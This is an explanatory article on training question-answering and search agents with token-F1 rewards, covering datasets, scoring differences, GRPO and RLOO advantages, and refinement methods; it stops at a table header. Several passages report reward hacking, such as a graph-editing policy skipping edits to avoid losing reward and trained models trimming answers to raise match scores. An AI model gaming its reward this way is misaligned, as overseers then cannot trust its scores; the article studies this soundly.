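# Reinforcement Learning with F1-Score Rewards for Short-Answer Question Answering

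## Short answers, the F1 score and learning from a reward

Short-answer question answering means answering a question with a name, date, number or brief phrase that someone can check against a stored reference answer. Since 2025, many research groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models for this task. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Many of these groups score attempts with token F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. Token F1 takes very little compute and gives partial credit for a partly matching answer. But it doesn't measure whether the meanings match, which causes most of its problems as a training signal.

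### Where the questions come from

Five datasets supply most of the questions. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) took real queries from Google's search engine and had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages, which gave 307,373 training examples. One query is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and the short answer, "jet-black", can be found with a single lookup. A single lookup is also usually enough for the questions in *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which gathered roughly 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia and quiz-league websites. One example is a question about the 1961 commando film inspired by a wartime campaign in the Aegean (*The Guns of Navarone*).

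Multi-step questions, which the literature calls multi-hop, need facts from more than one place. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a model must first find out that this president was Sam Nujoma, and then that Hifikepunye Pohamba followed him. The example comes from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which chains single-step questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowdworkers wrote 112,779 questions from Wikipedia paragraphs, some of them comparisons with a yes or no answer. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, the largest of the three sets, with 192,606 questions generated from templates and the Wikidata database.

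Answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA average 1.94 words, so any word-overlap score is coarse. For example, a two-word answer can score only 0, 0.5 or 1 against a two-word reference.

A score that depends only on the final answer also ignores the reasoning behind it. Trivedi and colleagues calculate that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. Skipping to the last step succeeds with some probability *r* that does not shrink as the number of steps grows. At *p* = 0.8 and four steps, working through every step succeeds about 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time does better. HotpotQA contains such shortcuts. One question asks which satirical novel a certain author is best known for, and the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without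 working out who the author is. MuSiQue's construction filters out such questions. This matters in training because a shortcut earns the same reward as the full reasoning when both end in the same words.

The reference answers also vary in quality. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to check a sample of training questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA for ambiguity and for wrong or incomplete references, and they discarded 62% of the sample. That figure relies on a single model, which may be strict, but the individual cases are plausible. One question asks where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed, and the only reference is the island of Koh Phi Phi, although the crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok.

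### Counting shared words

Token F1 for answers goes back to *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark of 107,785 questions, each answered by a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. *SQuAD* scored how well systems picked out the right stretch using exact match and F1, both of which ignore punctuation and articles.

This clean-up is called normalisation. The usual version, shown in the code in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", collapses repeated spaces and splits the text at the remaining spaces. The tokens in token F1 are the resulting whole words, not the word fragments, also called tokens, that a language model reads and writes.

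Let *a* be the normalised answer with |*a*| words, *r* the normalised reference with |*r*| words, and *o* the number of words they share. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P=\frac{o}{|a|},\qquad R=\frac{o}{|r|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2o}{|a|+|r|}$$

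F1 is 0 when the two answers share no words. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the form on the far right as a reward for a model that learns to search. That form is easier to reason with, because each extra word adds one to the denominator without changing the numerator.

The other two scores are all-or-nothing:

$$\mathrm{EM}(a,r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \mathrm{Sub}(a,r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r \text{ appears inside } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

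EM is exact match. Sub is substring match, which Song and colleagues call cover exact match.

Take the reference "Paris" and the answer "Paris is the capital". Normalisation removes "the" and leaves three words, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Exact match gives 0, because the strings differ, and substring match gives 1, because "paris" appears in the answer. A few more answers to the same question show how far the scores can part:

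| Answer (reference: "Paris") | Token F1 | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, France | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is the capital | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| It is Paris or Lyon | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit is useful because people who understand a passage can still word their answers differently. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's SQuAD answers against other people's, humans reached only 77.0% on exact match but 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches were differences in where the phrase started or ended. For example, one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair with an F1 of 0.67, though both had understood the passage. But SQuAD answers were always spans of a given text, while a language model can write anything, so F1 is now used to score far more kinds of answer than its designers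 had in mind.

When a question has several references, the program computes the score against each and keeps the highest, so partial matches with different references don't add up. For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues accept a Wikipedia entity's aliases as well as the given answer. For QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, *BOS Summary* (2026) follows the convention that if at least half of the references mark a question as unanswerable, the model must abstain to get any credit.

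### One name, several programs

Implementations of token F1 differ in how they count repeated words. Rajpurkar and colleagues treat an answer as a bag of words, in which every occurrence counts, and the scorer in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) does the same. *XL-DocBench* (2026) and Wan and colleagues use sets, in which a repeated word counts once. Against the reference "Paris", the answer "Paris Paris Paris" scores 0.5 with bags and 1 with sets.

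Scorers also differ in how they handle punctuation. The *ML-AutoResearch* code deletes it, so the reference answer "jet-black" for John Wilkes Booth's hair becomes "jetblack", and the answer "jet black" scores 0. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces hyphens with spaces, so the same answer scores 1. Deleting punctuation also makes "3.5" identical to "35". The *XL-DocBench* scorer keeps decimal points, hyphens and percent signs.

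The score also depends on whether articles are removed. The written definition in Wan and colleagues mentions lowercasing and punctuation but not articles, so under that rule "Paris is the capital" has four words and scores 0.4. Removing articles can also delete meaningful text. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark on clinical nutrition in Indonesian, the standard clean-up removes the "A" from "vitamin A", so "vitamin A" and "vitamin" count as an exact match. Of the benchmark's 911 reference answers, 67 contain a standalone "a".

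For yes/no questions, HotpotQA's own script gives 0 unless the whole answer matches. If the reference is "yes", the answer "yes, both" scores 0, whereas the ordinary formula would give it 0.67. Readers can't tell from a reported F1, or from a reward described only as "F1", which of these scoring choices were made.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output given the question. Training repeats a short cycle.

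1. The policy produces several rollouts for a question. A rollout is one complete attempt, with any reasoning and searches along the way and the final answer at the end.
2. A program extracts the final answer and scores it. This number is the reward.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with higher rewards become more probable and those with lower rewards less so.

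In the agent that Wan and colleagues built, a rollout may include up to ten turns of web searching, page reading or answering. The only reward comes at the end and scores the whole attempt with a single number, which is zero if the model never produces an answer in the required tags. The next section covers how algorithms such as the widely used GRPO turn that number into updates to individual weights.

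Many training recipes add a restraint. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model (which has nothing to do with reference answers), and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, include this term in the standard objectives. Without the other details, the quantity to maximise is

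$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_θ is the policy with weights θ, *y* a rollout, *R* its reward, and π_ref the frozen copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own outputs of log π_θ(*y*) − log π_ref(*y*). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the policy often produces outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, and in practice it is often small. Song and colleagues set it to 0 for one model and 0.0001 for another, and Wan and colleagues leave the term out. In the objective as written here, with β at 0.0001, a divergence of 100 would subtract only 0.01 from the reward, so the penalty would do little to restrain a policy that had found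 a way to raise its F1.

### Why F1 need not be differentiable

Neural networks usually learn from gradients. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Token F1 seems to rule this out because it counts words in a finished text. A tiny change in the weights either leaves that text unchanged or swaps one word for another, so the score stays the same or jumps.

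The way round this is to work on the average score over everything the policy might say. Suppose a policy answers "Paris" with probability 0.2 and "Paris is the capital" with probability 0.8. Its expected F1 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Move a tenth of the probability to the shorter answer and the expected F1 rises to 0.65. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, and the probabilities change smoothly with the weights. In symbols, for a question *x*:

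$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Only the log-probability of the output is differentiated. The reward *R* is a number that multiplies this gradient, so the program has to evaluate *R* but never differentiate it. Wan and colleagues derive the same result for multi-turn agents, where the gradient also has no term for the search engine's behaviour because that behaviour does not depend on the model's weights. Any function that returns a number can therefore serve as a reward, such as a word count, an exact-match check or another model's score.

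The toy policy also shows that the choice of score used as the reward matters. Under exact match, its expected reward is 0.2, and training would push the policy strongly towards the bare "Paris". Under substring match, both answers already score 1, so the reward gives no signal to favour either.

### Measuring with F1 and training on it

When F1 is used only for evaluation, it is computed after the model has finished learning. Its quirks add error to the results, but the ranking of systems may still hold if the quirks affect every system equally. *IndoNutriQA* makes this argument about BLEU, another word-overlap score. BLEU's handling of punctuation lowers the scores, but it applies to all systems equally, so their order stays the same. The argument fails when the score is used as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The model can then learn to exploit a quirk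 that would only make a benchmark slightly less accurate.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring rather than through better answers. A set-based F1 with a generous normaliser has such flaws. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising during training while the answer quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This can happen even if the model doesn't exploit any single obvious flaw, because a score that tracks quality well for the model's early outputs may track it badly for the unusual outputs that later training favours.

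A match score can rise without an equal gain in correctness. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, examined TTRV, a method that trains models to answer questions about images by rewarding answers that agree with the model's other attempts. Across eight datasets and three model sizes, they found 4,131 cases where exact match went from wrong to right. In 72.3% of them, the untrained model's response had already contained an acceptable answer, and training had only trimmed or reworded it. Average exact match rose by 3.36 points, while the share of responses containing a correct answer fell by 0.41 points. These figures do not carry over to F1 training, because TTRV rewards agreement instead. F1 should, if anything, push models towards bare answers more directly, since every extra word lowers the score. Some of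 that trimming is welcome because the task calls for short answers, but it should not be mistaken for new knowledge.

It therefore helps to test a model with a different measure from the one it trained on. Song and colleagues train on F1 but report substring match and the verdicts of a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, on whether each answer agrees in meaning with the reference. On HotpotQA, their best model gets 65.4% by substring match and 75.0% by the judge. Wan and colleagues also start with F1 as the reward and test with a judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash. They had first checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found strong agreement with their own.

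## How an F1 score becomes a weight update

Researchers used F1 as a reward to train question-answering systems as early as 2017, long before language models could search the web. They compared each answer's F1 score with a baseline, and today's search agents still learn this way.

### The first systems trained on F1

The systems of that time read a single passage and predicted the positions of the answer's first and last words. Supervised training favoured the reference answer's positions and treated every other choice as equally wrong. *DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". "Warriors" would be a fair answer, but the supervised loss treats it no better than "history", another word in the same sentence. Under F1, "Warriors" scores 0.29 and "history" scores 0.

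Xiong and colleagues therefore added F1 as a reward. For each question, their system sampled one answer and also computed a greedy answer by taking the most probable choice at every step. The F1 of the sampled answer minus the F1 of the greedy answer set the direction and size of the update. The greedy score is a baseline that measures how well the model already does. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy and leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer. Researchers call the method self-critical because the baseline comes from the model itself.

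With F1 as the only reward, the system hardly learned because there were so many possible answers to try. Xiong and colleagues therefore kept the supervised loss and trained on both together. This mixed objective performed worse than purely supervised training at first but soon overtook it.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, objected to the self-critical baseline because it can penalise partly correct answers. If the reference is "Denver Broncos" and the greedy answer matches it, the greedy answer has an F1 of 1. A sampled answer of "champion Denver Broncos" scores 0.8, so the difference is −0.2 and the update makes that answer less likely, even though its end position is right. Hu and colleagues instead compared the two answers and reinforced whichever scored higher, in proportion to the gap. Their update never penalises a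 partly correct answer, but it no longer follows the exact gradient of expected F1. In their tests on SQuAD, going back to the self-critical method lowered exact match by 0.4 points and F1 by 0.5 points.

By 2023 the models wrote their answers out word by word. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Extractive Question Answering Using Encoder-Decoder Models with Constrained Decoding*, trained BART-base, a small text-generating model, with an F1 reward. The three studies found almost the same benefit on SQuAD:

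| Study | Exact match, without and with the F1 reward | F1, without and with the F1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 73.8 → 74.5 | 82.1 → 83.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | 78.2 → 78.9 | 85.4 → 86.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 78.1 → 78.8 | 87.2 → 88.0 |

The reward raised exact match by less than a point in models that had already learned the task from labelled answers. In DCN+, a change to the network's architecture contributed more than the reward did. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) covers reinforcement learning under the heading "Additional Tricks".

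### One rollout of a search agent

In 2025 reinforcement learning became the main way to train such systems. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, to search the live web. The model had no example searches to imitate, and its main reward was the F1 score of its final answer.

Suppose the question is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" and the reference is "Hifikepunye Pohamba". A rollout might go like this:

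1. The model writes some reasoning between a pair of tags, for example that it must first find out who the first president was.
2. It writes a search request in a fixed format. The program pauses the model, runs the search and adds ten results to the text, each with a title, a web address and a short extract.
3. The model reasons again, then searches again or asks to open some of the pages. A separate reading agent goes through those pages piece by piece and returns notes on what is relevant. The model can make up to ten such tool calls.
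4. It writes its final answer between answer tags, say "President Hifikepunye Pohamba".
5. The program extracts the text between the answer tags, lowercases it, removes punctuation and computes F1. Two of the three words match the two-word reference, so the reward is 0.8. Had the tags been missing or malformed, the reward would have been −1.
6. The program compares this reward with those of the other rollouts for the same question and updates the weights.

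A finished rollout is one long text, part generated by the model and part retrieved from the web. The update changes the probability of each token it covers, so it must treat the two parts differently. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, point out that without a correction the model would learn to predict retrieved text that it did not generate. Both groups therefore leave the retrieved tokens out of the loss, which is called masking. The model still reads the retrieved text and bases its next words on it.

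Zheng and colleagues drew 80,000 training questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, three quarters of them multi-hop. To make the model search rather than answer from memory, they removed any question for which at least one of ten responses sampled from the starting model contained the reference answer. Each training step used 256 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 4,096. Wan and colleagues, who tested DeepResearcher against their own agent, report that its training lasted only 34 steps. That would cover about 8,700 questions, roughly a ninth of the dataset.

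Over those steps, F1 on evaluation questions rose from 0.375 to about 0.55. Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it accepted 66.6% of DeepResearcher's answers and 37.7% of those from Search-o1, an agent that also searched the web but relied on prompting alone. DeepResearcher scored highest on three datasets it had not trained on, including Bamboogle, where it scored 72.8% and the next-best model, Song and colleagues' R1-Searcher, scored 65.6%.

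The comparison is less clear on Natural Questions. Search-R1, an agent trained on exact match with a local copy of Wikipedia, had the higher F1 (45.4 against 39.6), while DeepResearcher scored slightly higher with the judge (61.9% against 60.0%). With 512 test questions, a gap of 1.9 points could easily be chance. The results show that an agent can learn to search from an F1 reward, but not how much F1 itself contributed, because the agents differed in many other ways.

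### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 0.8 is good on a question where most attempts fail, but poor on one where most attempts score 1. The advantage accounts for this by measuring how far a rollout's reward is above or below a baseline. PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward, which is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no second network.

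For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *R*₁ to *R_G*, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad \bar R=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

The standard deviation σ measures the spread of rewards in the group. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by *G* when calculating it, while Wan and colleagues divide by *G* − 1, which gives slightly smaller advantages.

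Every token the model wrote in rollout *i* then receives the same advantage. In its simplest form, the update moves the weights in the direction

$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_{t\in M_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},x)$$

where *M_i* is the set of tokens in rollout *i* that the model wrote itself, *y_{i,t}* is the token at position *t*, and *x* is the question. A positive advantage makes these tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

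GRPO also includes a safeguard, called clipping, for rollouts produced before the weights last changed. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, typically by 20%, the token stops contributing to the update. Zheng and colleagues make a single update per batch, so the ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect. Wan and colleagues refresh the sampling model only every eight steps, so clipping can matter in their GRPO runs.

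### A group of five

Wan and colleagues came across a question about a composer's date of birth, with the reference answer "2 June 1943". Suppose the policy makes five attempts, none of them correct. A missing answer scores 0 here, as it does in their agent. The last column gives the leave-one-out advantage, an alternative explained below.

| Final answer | Exact match | Token F1 | GRPO advantage from F1 | Leave-one-out advantage from F1 |
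|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| 3 June 1943 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| 1943 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.49 |
| (no answer) | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.49 |

The average F1 is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantage of "June 1943" is (0.8 − 0.39) / 0.33, or about 1.2. Under exact match, all five rollouts score the same. Each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so in practice programs add a tiny constant to σ.)

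Much of the training signal from F1 is useful, because the update favours rollouts that found the right year over one that answered with a city and one that never answered. But the update most strongly reinforces an incomplete date, followed by a false one. It does not reinforce the correct day, because no rollout found it.

If one rollout answers "2 June 1943" instead of "Paris", it scores 1 and gets an advantage of 1.2. The advantage of "June 1943" falls by half to 0.6, and that of "1943" goes from 0.3 to −0.3. The same answer can therefore gain or lose probability depending on what else the model sampled. In this way, partial credit can lead the policy towards the full answer, but only if the policy sometimes produces that answer. If all five rollouts say "June 1943", they tie at 0.8 and the update is zero, just as it would be if all five were completely wrong.

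### Sparse and dense rewards

Exact match is a sparse reward because most attempts at a hard question score 0 and only a perfect one scores 1. F1 is denser because it also distinguishes between imperfect attempts. GRPO's training signal depends on how often the rollouts within a group differ in score.

Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue, sampling rollouts in groups of five per question. Early in training, between 4.5% and 4.8% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If every question were equally hard, nearly four in five groups would contain no exact match and so would give no signal under an exact-match reward. Real questions vary in difficulty, and exact matches cluster on the easy ones, so the actual share is even higher.

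Larger groups help too. By the same calculation, slightly under half of the groups would have no exact match with 16 rollouts, the number used in DeepResearcher. Jayadas and colleagues say that a small model may need a larger group rather than a denser reward. They suggest that exact match did worse in their experiments because rewards varied too little within groups, but they did not record that variation, so this remains a hypothesis.

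F1 also can't distinguish between rollouts that never produce an answer. At the start of the same training runs, 72% to 75% of rollouts ended without a valid answer, and all of them scored 0 under plain F1 as well. Even a dense reward like F1 can't guide the policy until some answers overlap with the reference.

### Dividing by the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards, which matters for a fractional score like F1. Suppose four of five rollouts tie and the fifth scores higher by *d*. The average rises by *d*/5, so the best rollout is 4*d*/5 above it, and the standard deviation is 2*d*/5. The best rollout therefore gets an advantage of 2 and the other four each get −0.5, whatever the value of *d*.

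For example, suppose the reference is "Paris" and all five rollouts answer with a long sentence containing that word. Four sentences have 20 words after normalisation and score 0.095, and the fifth has 19 words and scores 0.1. The fifth rollout gets an advantage of 2 for being one word shorter. It would get the same advantage if it were the only correct answer and the other four scored 0. The effect grows with group size, so a single slightly better rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9. The advantage shrinks only when the gap between the scores is close to the tiny constant added to σ.

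*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, nonetheless defends the division as a way to bring out differences between answers to the same question, which keeps the signal usable when rewards are sparse. If only one rollout in 16 succeeds, the policy should learn a lot from it. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With F1, it also gives extra weight to questions where the rollouts differ only in wording.

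### Leave-one-out baselines

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) keeps the comparison within the group and drops the division. Its baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{LOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

A rollout's own reward plays no part in its baseline, so the average update still follows the gradient of the expected reward. The advantages also preserve the size of the differences in reward. In the long-sentence example, dropping one word gives an advantage of about 0.005, whereas being the only correct rollout gives an advantage of 1. In the date example, every advantage keeps its sign and the order stays the same. The policy still moves towards "June 1943" because that preference comes from F1 rather than the algorithm.

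*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for using RLOO to train models on human preferences, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible next words, so its updates are fairly stable and don't need PPO's extra machinery. In the paper's PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it made no meaningful difference. RLOO beat PPO across the paper's datasets and models. The tasks were chat and summarisation, scored by a learned reward model, so the results may not carry over to search agents trained on F1.

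Wan and colleagues tested a search agent and found that RLOO clearly outperformed GRPO. They attribute this to RLOO always learning from fresh rollouts, not to GRPO's division by σ, because Dr. GRPO, which drops the division but still reuses older rollouts, did no better than GRPO. This suggests that the distortion matters less in practice than the arithmetic implies. But they seem to have used a model judge's right-or-wrong verdicts as the reward. Such verdicts can't produce the tiny gaps that F1 does, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the division does under F1.

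### One score for the whole rollout

Under both algorithms, every token in a rollout shares one advantage. Suppose one rollout on the Namibia question searches for the country's first president and correctly finds Sam Nujoma, but then misreads a page and answers "Hage Geingob", the third president. Another runs a pointless search and recalls the correct answer, "Hifikepunye Pohamba", from memory. The update makes the first rollout's good search less likely and the second rollout's pointless search more likely.

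Over many rollouts these errors should partly cancel out, because good searches lead to correct answers more often than pointless ones do. But learning this way takes many samples, and it takes more as rollouts get longer and contain more decisions. The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. With equal advantages, a token in a 4,000-token rollout gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 400-token rollout, so a long failed rollout is penalized less per token than a short one.

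*DeepSeekMath* describes an alternative called process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. A mistaken step therefore lowers the advantage of its own tokens and all earlier ones, but no longer affects the tokens that follow. This method requires an extra model, which can score steps wrongly. Jayadas and colleagues list several recent search agents that score individual steps, for example by whether a search was necessary or how much information a turn added.

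For preference training, Ahmadian and colleagues instead treat the whole response as a single action, since the reward model scores only complete responses. They found that this worked at least as well as treating each token as a separate decision. A search agent is a harder case because its later choices depend on what the web returns.

Zheng and colleagues saw useful habits appear without any step-level reward. The number of tool calls rose during training, and was still rising at the end for four-hop questions. In one example, the model found the right answer with its first tool call and then made further calls to check it. The F1 score would have been the same without those checks, but a high reward on that rollout reinforces them anyway.

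## Training a model to refine drafts, evidence and answers

DeepResearcher sometimes checked an answer it had already found, but it would have earned the same reward without checking. Other groups make revision a separate step of the task, and some base part of the reward on it. A policy can refine the evidence it retrieves, a stored knowledge base or its own draft answer, and the role of F1 differs among the three.

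| What the policy refines | What goes in | What comes out | Where F1 enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | A question and the documents from each search | Short notes, then an answer | It scores the policy's own answer |
| A knowledge base | A question and a graph of stored facts | Edits to the graph | It scores the answer another model gives from the graph |
| Its own draft | A question and a first answer | A second answer | It could score both answers, but most studies use a right-or-wrong reward |

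### Notes between searches

AutoRefine is a search agent that summarises the documents from each search before it searches again or answers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, trained it on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, mostly using Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters. Each search adds three Wikipedia documents to the text, and the model is prompted to write its summary of them between a pair of "refine" tags.

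One test question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The first search returns a page on Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of the field. Two other agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, stopped there and answered "Wilhelm Wundt". AutoRefine noted that Wundt was the founder, searched for his father and correctly answered "Maximilian Wundt".

The reward is the F1 of the final answer, computed on sets of words, with a small fallback for good notes:

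$$R=\begin{cases}F_1(a,r) & \text{if } F_1(a,r)>0\\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1(a,r)=0 \text{ and the notes contain every word of } r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The check searches all the notes in a rollout together for the reference's words, so it doesn't measure whether the model understood them. It also applies only to answers that share no words with the reference. The wrong answer "Wilhelm Wundt" therefore scores 0.5 for its overlap with the reference, five times the credit for good notes.

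GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, so even a credit of 0.1 can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues sampled five rollouts per question. If one rollout earns the credit and the others score 0, it gets the same advantage as a lone correct answer would. If another rollout answers correctly, the one with good notes gets an advantage of −0.3 and the remaining three get −0.6. The credit therefore matters most on questions the policy can't yet answer, where F1 alone would give no signal.

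Shi and colleagues also trained versions without the credit, and versions with neither the credit nor the notes. The table shows exact match in per cent, averaged over three single-lookup and four multi-hop datasets. The instruct model, unlike the base model, has had extra training to follow instructions.

| Version | Base, single-lookup | Base, multi-hop | Instruct, single-lookup | Instruct, multi-hop |
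|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and credit | 51.2 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 32.2 |
| Notes only | 47.7 | 30.1 | 47.8 | 27.2 |
| Neither | 47.5 | 18.9 | 46.6 | 23.3 |

Writing notes helped the base model a lot on multi-hop questions but hardly at all on questions that need one lookup. The credit added between 1.5 and 5 points. Shi and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so the smaller differences are less certain.

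With neither feature, AutoRefine averaged 31.2% and 33.3% across all seven datasets. Search-R1, which trained on exact match, averaged 31.2% and 33.6% with the same two models. So AutoRefine's lead over Search-R1 seems to come from the notes and the credit, not from using F1 as the reward.

### Editing a knowledge base

AutoRefine's notes disappear once the model has answered. DeepRefine makes lasting changes to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as "American Idol (season 3) – winner – Fantasia Barrino". Huang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRefine*, trained a policy to repair such graphs one question at a time:

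1. The program retrieves the triples closest to the question, and the policy judges whether they are enough to answer it. If they are, it makes no edits.
2. If they aren't, the program adds neighbouring triples and the policy judges again, up to a set number of times.
3. The policy writes a diagnosis of what is missing, wrong or redundant.
4. It lists its edits. It can insert a triple, delete one or rename an entry.
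5. A separate reader model with fixed weights answers the question from the original graph and from the edited one. The reward is the second answer's F1 minus the first's.

In one case the graph listed Kree Harrison as the runner-up of that *American Idol* season, while the source text named Diana DeGarmo. The policy deleted the false triple and inserted the right one.

Huang and colleagues trained models with four and eight billion parameters to edit graphs, using 4,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on five other datasets. To measure the effect of training, they used two retrieval methods that pass triples straight to the reader. The reader's F1 averaged 31.9 on the original graphs, 35.5 after the untrained eight-billion-parameter model had edited them, and 36.7 after the trained version had. With the smaller model, F1 averaged 35.2 before training and 35.9 after. Most of the gain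 therefore came from the repair procedure itself, while reinforcement learning contributed about a quarter of it for the larger model and a fifth for the smaller.

The policy chose its edits using some of the test questions, but not their reference answers. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested the edited graphs on questions not used in the editing. With the larger policy, F1 still rose by 1.5 to 2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by 4.6 to 5.9 points on MuSiQue.

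The reward doesn't measure the accuracy of most of what the policy writes. For a question about the 2010 population of a city popular with tourists, the policy inserted nine population figures, including Palermo's and Seattle's, but the question needed only Nanjing's. F1 depends on the reader's answer, so an error in the other eight figures would lower the reward only if it misled the reader.

Early in training, the policy also avoided losing reward by judging more questions answerable at first sight. For those questions it made no edits and received a guaranteed reward of zero. Huang and colleagues call this "a kind of reward hacking". It makes sense under the group comparison, because when edits do more harm than good on average, a rollout with no edits scores above its group's average. Later in training, the policy shifted to longer reasoning and its reward kept rising.

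### Why F1 did badly at building graphs

A team with some of the same members had earlier decided against F1 for a related task. In *AutoGraph-R1*, Tsang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to build a knowledge graph from documents, which a fixed reader then used to answer questions. They argued that F1 was too brittle a reward because small changes in the reader's phrasing can change the score a lot, so the graph builder would be rewarded or penalized for the reader's wording even when the graph was equally good.

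Tsang and colleagues used two other rewards. When the graph itself supplies the facts, the reward is a model's judgement of whether the reference answer follows from the retrieved triples. When the graph serves as an index for finding passages, the reward is the share of known supporting passages that the retriever finds. To compare these rewards with F1, they also trained seven-billion-parameter graph builders on F1, with the other settings unchanged. The table gives the reader model's F1, averaged over five datasets.

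| Retrieval method | Untrained builder | Trained on F1 | Trained on the other reward |
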